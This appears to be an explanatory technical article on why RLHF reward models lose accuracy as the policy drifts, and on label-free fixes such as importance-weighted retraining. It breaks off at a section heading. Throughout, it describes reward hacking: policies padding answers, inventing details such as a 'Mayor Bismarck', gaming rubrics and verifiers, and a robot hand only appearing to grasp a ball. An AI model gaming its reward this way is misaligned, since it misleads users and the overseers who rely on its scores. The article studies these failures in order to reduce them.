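# Adapting reward models to policy outputs without new human labels

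## Why does a reward model go wrong as its policy changes?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices and can then score any response. The language model, called the policy, then learns to produce responses that score highly. OpenAI used this method to build InstructGPT in 2022, and it became the standard way to fit a language model to human preferences.

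A reward model learns from people's judgments of responses written by an early version of the policy. Training then changes what the policy writes, so the reward model ends up scoring text unlike the text it learned from. Its scores keep rising while the answers stop improving or get worse. The direct fix is to collect new human labels, but that is slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to update the reward model without them.

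### From human comparisons to a trained policy

Most later work copies the pipeline from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 training prompts, and a pretrained model learned to imitate them. The resulting model is called the SFT model.

Next came the reward model. Labelers ranked between four and nine model responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. Most of the responses came from supervised models. The reward model takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number. Its training loss rests on a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, in which the difference between two scores fixes the probability of a preference:

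$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the response the person chose, $y_l$ the one the person rejected, and $r$ the reward model's score. The Bradley-Terry loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 1.2 and response B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is σ(0.8), or 69%. If the person chose A, the loss is 0.37. If the person chose B, the loss is 1.17, and training moves the two scores towards each other and then past each other. Adding 100 to both scores would change nothing, so a score has meaning only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt. The loss includes only pairs that somebody compared,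 so the network's scores for kinds of response that nobody compared are extrapolations.

In the last step the policy starts as a copy of the SFT model and trains by reinforcement learning, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). It writes responses to prompts that carry no human labels, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more probable. To keep the policy from wandering too far, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a KL penalty from the score:

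$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

The fraction compares how probable the response is under the policy $\pi$ and under the SFT model. Averaged over the policy's own responses, its logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty. With β at 0.05, a response that has become 1,000 times as probable as it was under the SFT model loses 0.05 × ln 1,000, or about 0.35. Response A from the example would drop from 1.2 to 0.85 and still beat an unpenalized B, so the penalty slows the policy's movement but doesn't stop it.

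### How the policy leaves the labeled data

Reinforcement learning moves the policy towards responses that score well, whether or not they deserve it, so responses that the SFT model would rarely have written become common. Length is the easiest change to see. In AlpacaFarm, a Stanford framework for testing methods that learn from feedback, the average response grew 2.3-fold, from 277.5 characters for the SFT model to 637.7 after 20 steps of PPO on simulated preferences (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023, appendix). The main text of *AlpacaFarm* mistakenly gives the second length in tokens, which makes the growth look roughly ninefold, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2024) repeats the error. An average of 637 tokens was impossible because the sampling settings cut every response off at 300.

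That is still a large shift. When asked for the five most common causes of stress, the SFT model listed them in one short sentence. After PPO, the model gave a numbered list with an explanation under each item. A reward model trained mostly on comparisons between short answers has little basis for judging the longer ones. The drift can also reverse: with real human comparisons, the average length reached 683 characters at 40 steps and dropped back to 496 by step 200.

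*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) treats the problem as distribution shift. The argument depends on the reward model being too limited to represent human preferences exactly, which is a safe assumption. Training therefore settles on the best compromise for the responses in its data, and the best compromise for the SFT model's responses generally differs from the best one for the current policy's. The two are sure to coincide only while the policy is identical to the SFT model, which typically means the first training step. After that, even unlimited comparisons between SFT responses would not fully solve the problem, because the reward model would still be fitted to the wrong distribution.

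A good score on a fixed test set is weak evidence that a reward model will work well in training, where it scores only what the current policy writes. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on standard benchmarks can mislead when the benchmarks' response pairs differ from the policy's outputs.

### Overoptimization and its two sources

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens when a policy trains against a reward model for too long. They connect it to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In their experiments, a large "gold" reward model stood in for people. The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the score that the policy was training on kept climbing. This late stage is called overoptimization. *Revisiting scaling laws for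 reward optimization* (2026) uses the word only for the stretch where a higher score strictly means less true reward, while Ackermann and colleagues also include the plateau before it. An exploit is a response, or a habit of responding, that earns a score far above its true worth.

The effect also occurs with human judges. Dubois and colleagues trained policies on human comparisons, had people evaluate them, and found that win rates rose and then fell as optimization continued. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty did not prevent the effect. Policies at the same distance from their starting point had the same gold reward regardless of the penalty's strength, so a stronger penalty worked like stopping early. They caution that this result may depend heavily on training settings.

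The errors behind overoptimization have different causes, and the possible remedies depend on the cause. A distributional error arises because the labeled data contained few responses like the ones the policy now writes. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on correct labels in which longer answers were always better. The model wrongly extrapolates this pattern and keeps scoring longer answers higher, well past the length at which people would stop preferring them.

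Some reward errors come from the human labels. AlpacaFarm's annotators preferred the longer of two outputs 62% of the time and the one with a list 69% of the time. The longer answer was probably often better, but a person who prefers length out of habit also rewards padding and made-up details. When asked who made Berlin, the policy trained on those human comparisons wrote a confident paragraph that included a period under "Mayor Otto von Bismarck", who was chancellor and never mayor. A reward model that accurately learns such a preference will be wrong even on responses like those it was trained on.

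Having the same people compare the policy's current responses would reduce errors from distribution shift but reproduce errors from biases in their judgments. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise separates the two by remedy, prescribing length-controlled evaluation and style-specific labels for verbosity bias, and repeated data collection and adversarial prompts for distribution shift. Label-free methods target errors from distribution shift, and there is a proof that no such method can correct certain reward errors.

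In practice the two kinds mix, and a result in AlpacaFarm suggests that distribution shift is not the only cause. Its simulated annotators flipped a quarter of their labels at random, to imitate the inconsistency of real people. With the flips, picking the highest-scoring of many responses eventually led to worse ones, while without them win rates kept rising over the range tested. The amount of search was the same in both cases, and only the quality of the labels differed. Noisy labels constrain the scores less, and optimization then finds the responses whose scores are least constrained. Real annotators are noisy too. A single person's choice differed from the majority of three others about 35% of the time.

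### Asking people again

The usual remedy is to collect new comparisons on the policy's current outputs, retrain the reward model, and then continue training the policy. Ouyang and colleagues note that their second and third steps can repeat indefinitely, although in practice only some of their comparisons came from PPO policies. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected over a million human comparisons in 14 weekly batches.

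Retraining the reward model on new preferences reduces overoptimization but doesn't eliminate it. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of collecting preferences, retraining the reward model and retraining the policy, using a gold reward model in place of human labelers. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, most of all when the training data kept the comparisons from every earlier round. For most variants the gains diminished after the third round, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth in every design they tried. Gao and colleagues had predicted similar diminishing gains. Under simplifying assumptions, their fitted curves imply that splitting a training run into k rounds raises the final gold reward by an amount proportional to log k, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from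 two to four.

Collecting new human labels also costs money. Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers 25 cents a pair, and labeling one set of 10,000 instructions cost them about 3,000 dollars. That is cheap for a research project with short single-turn prompts. For serious use, the online book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the cost of getting the most out of human data at hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, spread over repeated rounds of training. It adds that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data, so outsiders cannot reuse another developer's data instead. ddkang estimates in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that high-quality human data for this stage of training costs more than the additional computing.

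Time may be the harder limit. The AlpacaFarm team planned to collect about 20,000 comparisons over two weeks, but its PPO runs peaked in under two hours on a single machine with eight GPUs. A policy's outputs can therefore shift away from the labeled data many times before a new batch arrives. Labels also become less useful as the policy improves. In Meta's later batches, annotators marked a sharply growing share of pairs as nearly equal because both responses were now good.

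### Verifiers and rubric judges in 2026

A developer might avoid the problem by replacing the learned reward model with a rule-based verifier, which checks a final answer against a known solution or runs a program against tests. Much reinforcement learning for mathematics and code already does this. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys where each approach fits. Verifiers give clear results without subjective human ratings, but they need a checkable answer, and many assess only the end result. Learned reward models can score answers to questions with no reference answer and can also grade intermediate steps. However, many still generalize unreliably when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes, especially those that output only a score, without a written critique.

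Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that verifiers can fail too, because a check on the final answer ignores how the model reached it. A lucky guess with invented reasoning therefore earns as much reward as a real derivation.

For open-ended work, the newer alternative is a rubric that breaks quality down into explicit criteria. A language model judges each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the drawback as a strong dependence on the quality of the judge. The formula matters too. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training on rubrics with a simple additive formula lowered the appropriateness of answers by 28.9 points in medicine and 11.2 in science, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. The additive formula rewarded added material. In medicine, naming a checklist item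 without analyzing it earned about a third as much reward as adding substantive material that was not requested.

Developers also combine these signals. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open ones did better than using either alone. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) still describes preference-based reward models as broadly applicable, though dependent on preference labels and hard to inspect. These models are no longer the natural choice for mathematics and code, but they remain in use where quality is a matter of human preference and no answer key exists, so developers still have to keep them current.

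### What is left when nobody may label anything new

Without new human comparisons, a developer can still use the kinds of material below. Each supports a family of methods that relies on an assumption in place of the missing human judgments.

- Old comparisons: reweighting methods, such as that of Ackermann and colleagues, give more weight to old pairs that the current policy would be likely to produce.
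- Unlabeled policy samples: adaptation methods fit the reward model to the new responses during training, as in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), while self-labeling methods have a model or a rule pick the winner and train on that pseudo-label.
- Assumed invariances: multi-view methods, one of which Lang and colleagues propose, treat two responses to the same prompt as two views of one thing and train the reward model to represent what they share.
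- Edits of known effect: corruption methods damage a good response, for instance by inserting a false statement, and label the original as the better of the two.
- Disagreement between models: adversarial methods train an attacker to find responses that one reward model scores highly and others do not, then teach the reward model to mark them down.
- Reference answers: joint-training methods keep teaching the reward model to rank trusted answers above the policy's latest output while the policy trains against it.

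## How is a recovery of agreement measured?

To check whether a label-free update worked, a researcher has to know which of the policy's current responses people would prefer, but these preferences are the labels the developer wanted to avoid collecting. Most experiments use a model's judgments instead, because they cost almost nothing.

### A large reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They held out a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then trained policies against these smaller models and scored the policies' responses with the gold model, using these scores only to detect overoptimization,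 not for training.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the difference in size is meant to mimic the gap between human preferences and what a reward model can represent. Later experiments use the same design with newer models. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) paired a gold model of 70 billion parameters with reward models of 8 billion. Ackermann and colleagues used a gold model of 8 billion and reward models of 1 to 2.8 billion.

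Gold labels are nearly free, so researchers can relabel the policy's outputs at any point in training and compare the method with what fresh labels would have achieved. With human annotators, this comparison would cost as much as the relabeling the method is meant to replace.

The design provides much less evidence about human judgment. The gold model is right by definition, so an experiment cannot reveal errors that come from people's own preferences. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, and mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. They also warn that reward models may resemble one another too closely for the results to carry over to people. If the gold model and the small model both score long answers too highly, padding counts as an improvement. The labels are also cleaner than real ones, since the gold model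 is always consistent. Success in this setting therefore shows that a method can repair errors from distribution shift under favorable conditions.

### Gold agreement and recovered share

Gold agreement is the share of pairs of current policy samples that a reward model ranks in the same order as the gold reward. For a reward model $r$, a gold reward $r^*$ and a policy $\pi$:

$$A(r) = \Pr_{x,\; y_1, y_2 \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y_1) > r(x,y_2) \iff r^*(x,y_1) > r^*(x,y_2) \,\big]$$

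Both responses in each pair come from the current policy and answer the same prompt. Random guessing would give 50% agreement. Agreement changes as the policy drifts, so a reported figure is hard to interpret unless the paper names the checkpoint that produced the pairs.

The recovered share puts a label-free method on a scale between doing nothing and asking again:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{A_{\text{adapted}} - A_{\text{frozen}}}{A_{\text{relabeled}} - A_{\text{frozen}}}$$

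In an invented example, the frozen reward model agrees with the gold reward on 62% of the policy's pairs. A reward model retrained with fresh gold labels reaches 74%, and one adapted without new labels reaches 68%. The label-free method gains 6 of the 12 points gained by retraining, so its recovered share is one half. The share would be zero if the method left agreement unchanged and negative if it lowered agreement.

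The test needs many pairs, and all three reward models have to rank the same ones. With 2,000 independent pairs for each model, the margin of error on the 6-point gain is about 3 points, so the recovered share could be anywhere from a quarter to three quarters, even if the 12-point gap were known exactly. Using the same pairs for every model usually narrows this range, because the models tend to get the same hard pairs wrong.

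What a point of agreement is worth to the policy depends on the kind of error. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, analyze a simple case in which the reward model's score equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. They solve their equation numerically, but a standard identity reduces it to a short formula. On average, the fraction of a rise in score that is a real rise in gold reward is

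$$\sin^2\!\big(\pi\,(A - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

In this hypothetical example, only 14% of the gain is real at 62% agreement, compared with 29% at 68% and 47% at 74%. The label-free method therefore roughly doubles the share of each gain that is real.

Under this formula, the gold reward never falls as the score rises. In actual training, overoptimization makes it fall, so the errors cannot all be independent noise. Wen and colleagues found that reward models with similar accuracy behaved differently when policies were optimized against them. With one gold model, the gold reward hardly dropped, while with another it declined for nearly every reward model they tried.

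Gold agreement also gives a near-tie the same weight as a gross exploit. When Bukharin and colleagues tested Textfooler, an attack that swaps words for synonyms, it produced a misranked pair on 18.8% of test prompts. None of these pairs met a stricter standard, which required an above-average score from the reward model and a gold score almost two standard deviations below average. A method can therefore raise agreement by correcting near-ties while leaving the worst exploits in place, so a careful test includes a separate check for them.

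### Why most papers report something else

Papers on label-free methods more often report the policy's average gold score or its win rate, which is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the policy's response to a reference response. Ackermann and colleagues define accuracy the same way as gold agreement, but report it only for a toy problem with two-dimensional actions. For language models, they report win rates and gold scores. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, however, compares its adapted reward models with ones trained on target labels.

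It makes sense to report a win rate because developers care about the final policy, and because it allows comparison with methods that have no separate reward model, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves. But a win rate depends on everything else that happened in training as well as on the quality of the reward model. Wen and colleagues point out that one can't tell from a bad final policy whether the reward model or the policy training was at fault. Similarly, a good final policy could be due to either. Methods that retrain the reward model partway through a run often make other changes at the same time. In Ackermann and colleagues' summarization test, using a new KL reference while keeping the old reward model raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, about two thirds of the full method's gain.

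The normalised drop ratio of Wen and colleagues puts a policy-side measure on a meaningful scale. It divides the gold reward a policy gains when trained on the reward model by the gold reward it gains when trained directly on the gold model, with identical settings. If the first run gains 0.6 and the second gains 1.0, the ratio is 0.6. The ratio resembles the recovered share, but it still depends on how the policy trains.

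According to Bukharin and colleagues, the only known reliable measure of a reward model's robustness is how long it takes the policy to start exploiting it. They concede that this measure is expensive because it requires human evaluation, and that small failures easily go unnoticed.

### The controls a fair test needs

- A reward model relabeled on current samples. It supplies the upper end of the scale, and it needs enough labels to be a serious competitor. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A weak competitor of that kind would make any label-free method look good.
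- Equal training steps. Extra rounds of reward-model training often bring extra policy updates. The baseline should get as many, and its best checkpoint should count as well as its last, since a long run may have passed its peak.
- The same KL reference. If the adapted run measures its KL penalty from a recent policy, the baseline should too. Otherwise the adapted policy simply has more freedom to move.
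- A reward model retrained on the old labels with a new random seed. The policy has learned to exploit one particular network, and a second network makes partly different mistakes. Swapping them can raise agreement on the policy's samples without any adaptation. In the synthetic tests of Bukharin and colleagues, two reward models differed only in the order of their training data, and an attacker still found responses that one scored highly and the other did not.
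- Several seeds for the whole pipeline. When Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented a self-labeling method by Lang and colleagues, its win rate averaged 57.1% over three seeds with a standard deviation of 9.7 points. A single run could have supported almost any conclusion.
- A judge unrelated to the gold reward. A judge that also supplied the training labels will favor policies that learned its quirks. Ackermann and colleagues replaced their gold model with GPT-4.1 nano in one test, but used it both to label the data and to judge the result. For attacks on publicly released reward models, Bukharin and colleagues relied on human judges and two separate language models.

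Measuring win rates requires all of these controls, but measuring gold agreement requires only some, because the researcher can hold the policy fixed and change only the reward model.

### Benchmark scores and trained policies

An easier check would be to run the updated reward model on a public benchmark, a fixed set of responses with known winners. Early evidence on whether benchmark scores predict results in use was mixed. In 2024 Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise and used each in turn as the gold standard for the others. Accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench had a correlation of 0.75 with results in best-of-N sampling, where the reward model only picks the highest-scoring of N responses, and 0.64 with results in PPO. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, RewardBench scores correlated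 negatively with RLHF results.

Newer benchmarks still do not fully predict downstream results. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test in which a reward model usually has to find the one good response among four. Across 113 reward models, the score correlated at 0.87 with best-of-N results. It was a weaker guide to PPO results. In runs with 17 reward models, low scores predicted poor results, but matched reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. A real gain in agreement may therefore leave a win rate unchanged.

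Some high-scoring reward models did badly in PPO. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, or when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. With mismatched base models, even the top-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy. Malik and colleagues saw the same pattern on other benchmarks, and they advise copying the recipe of a good reward model rather than downloading the model itself.

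A benchmark predicts the results of policy training better when it is closer to the reward model's intended use. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes policy training with 17 reward models. Accuracy on a purpose-built cultural benchmark explained more than 60% of the variation in results, while accuracy on M-RewardBench, a general multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10%, and the relationship was not statistically significant. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) likewise reports that its benchmark correlates more strongly with PPO results than other benchmarks do.

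For reward models that write out their reasoning, the content of that reasoning also matters. *R-Align* (2026) found that how often a model picked the right winner only weakly predicted RLHF results. A score that also considered the reasoning correlated with those results at 0.947 on one dataset.

Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from using a benchmark whose responses came from the policy's own starting model. The rank correlation rose slightly for PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65, and fell for best-of-N, from 0.75 to 0.64. The quality of the paired responses mattered more. For PPO, the most predictive pairs combined a response the gold model ranked high with one it ranked near the middle, probably because training pushes the policy into that upper range. This is a reason to test on samples from the trained policy, as gold agreement does, rather than from the model it started as.

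A useful update can even lower a reward model's benchmark score. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) retrained a reward model for image-describing systems on the policy's own outputs, using labels from automatic checks. Using the retrained model to choose among 16 candidate captions lowered the rate of captions mentioning absent objects by 5.1 points compared with the policy's default output. Two reward models that had not been trained on the policy's outputs brought no such improvement, yet they scored 66.9% and 68.2% on the benchmark VL-RewardBench, against 61.5% for the retrained model. The result comes from best-of-N selection, not policy training, and the same object check was used both to label the caption pairs and to measure the outcome.

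## Can old labels be reweighted to fit the new policy?

The label-free update that needs the fewest resources retrains the reward model on the old comparisons, weighting each one by how likely the current policy is to write such a pair. Ackermann and colleagues used this technique, called importance weighting, in a training method named off-policy corrected reward modeling (OCRM). OCRM beat standard reinforcement learning in all six settings they tried, but the weights were so nearly equal that they can explain little of the improvement. Most of it probably comes from another part of the method, a KL penalty that follows the policy.

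### Deriving the weight

Suppose the SFT model wrote two responses to a prompt and a person chose one of them. The probability of that record is a product of four factors: the probability of the prompt, the probability of each response, and the probability that a person prefers the first response to the second. If the current policy had written the same two responses, only the response probabilities would be different. Dividing one product by the other gives the importance weight:

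$$w(x,y_w,y_l) = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

The prompt and label probabilities cancel in each old pair's weight. The label probability cancels because a person comparing two texts gives the same verdict whichever model wrote them, so any bias in the verdict stays in the data. Multiplying each old pair's Bradley-Terry loss by its weight and averaging the results gives, in expectation, the loss on pairs from the current policy.

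For example, if a pair's chosen response is three times as probable under the policy as under the SFT model, and its rejected response is half as probable, the pair's weight is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. A loss of 0.37 on that pair then counts as 0.56.

The calculation requires the probability of each old response under both the SFT model and the policy, but no new responses. Ackermann and colleagues list the need for these probabilities as a limitation, because a developer may not know them if other models wrote some of the compared responses. The SFT model must also give some probability to everything the policy can write. Language models formally meet this condition because they never assign a response a probability of exactly zero.

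Wenxuan Zhou and colleagues introduced an earlier method, Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO), in 2024 to make DPO work more like training on the policy's current outputs. WPO multiplies the DPO loss on each pair by the policy's probabilities for the two responses, without dividing by the SFT model's probabilities. Ackermann and colleagues show that this matches the correct weight only if the SFT model gave every response the same probability. Suppose the policy gives response A a probability of 2% and response B 1%, while the SFT model gave them 2% and 0.01%. WPO gives A twice the weight of B, although the correct ratios are 1 for A and 100 for B. WPO therefore favors responses that the policy produces often, even if the SFT model produced them just as often.

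*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Phuc, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) also applies importance weights to DPO and related methods, whose results can likewise get worse as training continues.

### When weighting can help

The argument for weighting starts from the compromise that a limited reward model has to make. Let $L_{\text{SFT}}$ and $L_\pi$ be the average Bradley-Terry losses on pairs from the SFT model and from the current policy, and let $\theta_{\text{SFT}}$ and $\theta_\pi$ be the reward-model parameters that minimize each. By definition,

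$$L_\pi(\theta_{\text{SFT}}) \ge L_\pi(\theta_\pi)$$

Ordinary training approaches $\theta_{\text{SFT}}$, so it gives an inconsistent estimate of $\theta_\pi$. Ackermann and colleagues point out that the policy's updates have the same problem because they depend on the reward model's scores. Weighted training approaches $\theta_\pi$ instead.

Under the underlying theory, which Hidetoshi Shimodaira published in 2000, weighting changes the fit a model reaches with unlimited data only if the model can't fit every region at once. For example, people might prefer longer answers up to 200 words and shorter ones beyond that, while the reward model can only add or subtract a fixed amount per word. If 90 of 100 old pairs lie below 200 words, the best fit rewards length. Once the policy writes mostly long answers, the other ten pairs might each get 20 times the weight of a short pair. The long pairs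 then outweigh the short ones by 200 to 90, and the best fit penalizes length, which is right for the policy's current outputs.

A more flexible reward model could learn the whole curve, rising to 200 words and falling afterwards. With enough data, it would learn the same curve with or without weights, so the weights would only add noise. Real reward models lie somewhere in between. A large network can come close to fitting every pair in its training set, and the closer it comes, the less the weights matter, because fewer errors are left to trade off against each other.

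Ackermann and colleagues also prove a bound on the error from limited data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the weighted estimate $\tilde\theta$ satisfies

$$L_\pi(\tilde\theta) - L_\pi(\theta_\pi) \;\le\; 4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N(\mathcal{F}) + W C \sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of labeled pairs, $C$ is the largest possible loss on one pair, and $W$ is the largest possible weight. The Rademacher complexity, $\mathfrak{R}_N(\mathcal{F})$, measures how well reward models of this kind can fit random labels. Both terms in the bound shrink as data accumulates, so the estimate converges to the right target. The bound for ordinary training without distribution shift is the same with $W = 1$.

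The last term grows in proportion to $W$ and shrinks with the square root of $N$, so a weight limit ten times larger requires a hundred times as many pairs to keep the term the same size. Ackermann and colleagues had 278,496 pairs in their summarization experiments. With that many pairs, at 95% confidence, the last term is about 0.005 times $C$ when $W$ is 1, but 113 times $C$ when $W$ is 22,000. No loss can exceed $C$, so the bound is uninformative in the second case.

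The team also gives an upper bound on how much worse ordinary training can be than weighted training, and that bound doesn't vanish with unlimited data. Because it is only an upper bound, it allows for a benefit from weighting but doesn't prove one.

### How much data is left after weighting

A weight of 22,000 is not extreme for a policy that has drifted from the SFT model by 5 nats (the natural-log unit of KL divergence) per response. A response typical of that policy is about e^5, or 148, times as probable as it was under the SFT model, so a pair of such responses has a weight of e^10, about 22,000. Weights average 1 over the SFT model's own pairs, so pairs like this must be very rare in the old data. If they all had exactly that weight, a set of 278,496 pairs would be expected to contain at most about 13 of them.

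The effective sample size expresses this loss as a number of equally weighted pairs:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If 99 pairs have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is about four, meaning the set carries about as much information as four equally weighted pairs. ByteDance (2025) includes effective sample size among the diagnostics in a reinforcement-learning library that uses importance weights to correct policy updates.

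When the logarithms of the weights follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, the effective sample size of $N$ pairs is roughly $N e^{-s^2}$. With $s$ equal to 3, 100,000 pairs carry the information of about 12. Under the same assumption, $s^2$ is twice the drift of a pair, or four times the drift per response, so a standard deviation of 3 corresponds to 2.25 nats per response. At 5 nats per response, $s^2$ is 20 and the effective sample size is about two for every billion pairs, so a single pair would dominate any realistic dataset. Ackermann and colleagues plot much larger divergences for the summarization policies, in the tens of nats.

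Reweighting cannot help when the policy learns an exploit that the SFT model almost never produced, because the old data contains no comparisons involving that exploit to upweight. It works best on habits that were present but uncommon in the labeled responses, such as unusually long answers.

There are two standard ways to tame the weights. Flattening raises each weight to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1, which pulls all of them towards 1. Relative weighting puts a mixture of the old and new distributions in the denominator, which caps the weight. Ackermann and colleagues use both at once:

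$$w_{\alpha}^{\eta} = \left(\frac{w}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,w}\right)^{\eta}$$

With α at 0.9, the fraction inside the brackets cannot exceed 10. Both techniques reduce noise but add some bias, and how much correction remains depends on the settings.

### The full method

In theory the reward model needs retraining after every policy update. That would take far too much computing, so OCRM works in stages:

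1. Train a reward model on the old pairs in the usual way, then train the policy against it on 100,000 generated responses.
2. Compute each old pair's probability under the current policy and under the SFT model, and turn the ratio into a flattened, relative weight.
3. Train a new reward model on the same pairs and labels with the weighted loss.
4. Make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty.
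5. Reset the optimizer and the value network, the part of PPO that predicts how much reward to expect, since both were fitted to the old reward model.
6. Train the policy on another 100,000 responses, then return to step 2.

Step 4 follows from the penalty's purpose, which is to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. If reweighting has made the new reward model accurate near the current policy, the penalty should keep the policy near that point rather than near the SFT model. But moving the penalty's reference point also lets the policy move much further in total, whether or not the reward model improves.

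The extra training time is small. On eight A100 GPUs, a three-stage run with a 1-billion-parameter model took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for PPO alone. Each new reward model took about 10 minutes to compute the weights and 42 to train.

Ackermann and colleagues first tested the method on a toy problem in which an action is a point on a square and the reward model has four hidden units. They used the raw weights, without flattening. The reward model's accuracy on the policy's current actions fell as the policy changed and recovered after weighted retraining. Three stages of the method came close to the best possible policy, while PPO stopped improving. The toy problem suits importance weighting unusually well because the reward model is far too small to fit the whole reward surface and the initial policy's actions are spread over most of the square. A language model's old responses, by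 contrast, cover very little of what a later policy can write.

### Results on summaries and chat

The language-model experiments used base models from the Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and answering AlpacaFarm instructions, limited to short answers. The gold reward model provided both the labels and the evaluations. In the table of win rates below, "RL" means PPO, except for Pythia 6.9B, where it means GRPO, which compares several responses to the same prompt and needs no value network.

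| Task and model | SFT | DPO | WPO | RL | OCRM, 2 stages | OCRM, 3 stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 43.7% | 47.0% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 64.8% | 64.5% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 70.3% | 71.5% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| TL;DR, Qwen 1.5B | 31.6% | 76.1% | 77.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| AlpacaFarm, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 12.4% | 10.9% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
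| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | 39.3% | 67.6% | 64.5% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three seeds, with standard deviations of 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for three-stage OCRM, so the 10.7-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Every other row uses one seed. In the main summarization comparison, PPO and three-stage OCRM both trained on 300,000 generated responses, and two-stage OCRM trained on 200,000. DPO and WPO stopped at 100,000 because longer training made them worse.

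The gains on AlpacaFarm are only about three points. WPO scores lower than DPO in three of the six rows, although Ackermann and colleagues describe its improvement over DPO as consistent.

The largest gain over PPO, 28 points, was on Pythia 2.8B, mainly because PPO did so badly there. PPO scored below DPO and even below its own result on the smaller Pythia 1B. The team did not tune the KL penalty for the 2.8B model, and a later experiment with a tuned penalty got much better results from ordinary reinforcement learning. Two-stage OCRM also scored slightly below DPO.

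OCRM kept its advantage over PPO when Ackermann and colleagues cut the number of labeled pairs, which is a little surprising because importance weighting should suffer most when data is scarce. DPO and WPO did better than both in that setting. OCRM also kept its advantage with GPT-4.1 nano as both labeler and judge, where the win rate was 57.0% for PPO, 62.9% for OCRM after two stages and 70.4% after three. In a single-seed run on summaries, a fourth stage raised the win rate from 71.7% to 74.4%, but a fifth raised it only to 74.9%, and by then the run had trained on 500,000 responses. OCRM's outputs were slightly less varied than PPO's, with 20 answers to the same prompt falling into an average of 11.3 groups of similar meaning, compared with 11.9 for PPO.

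### How much the weights contribute

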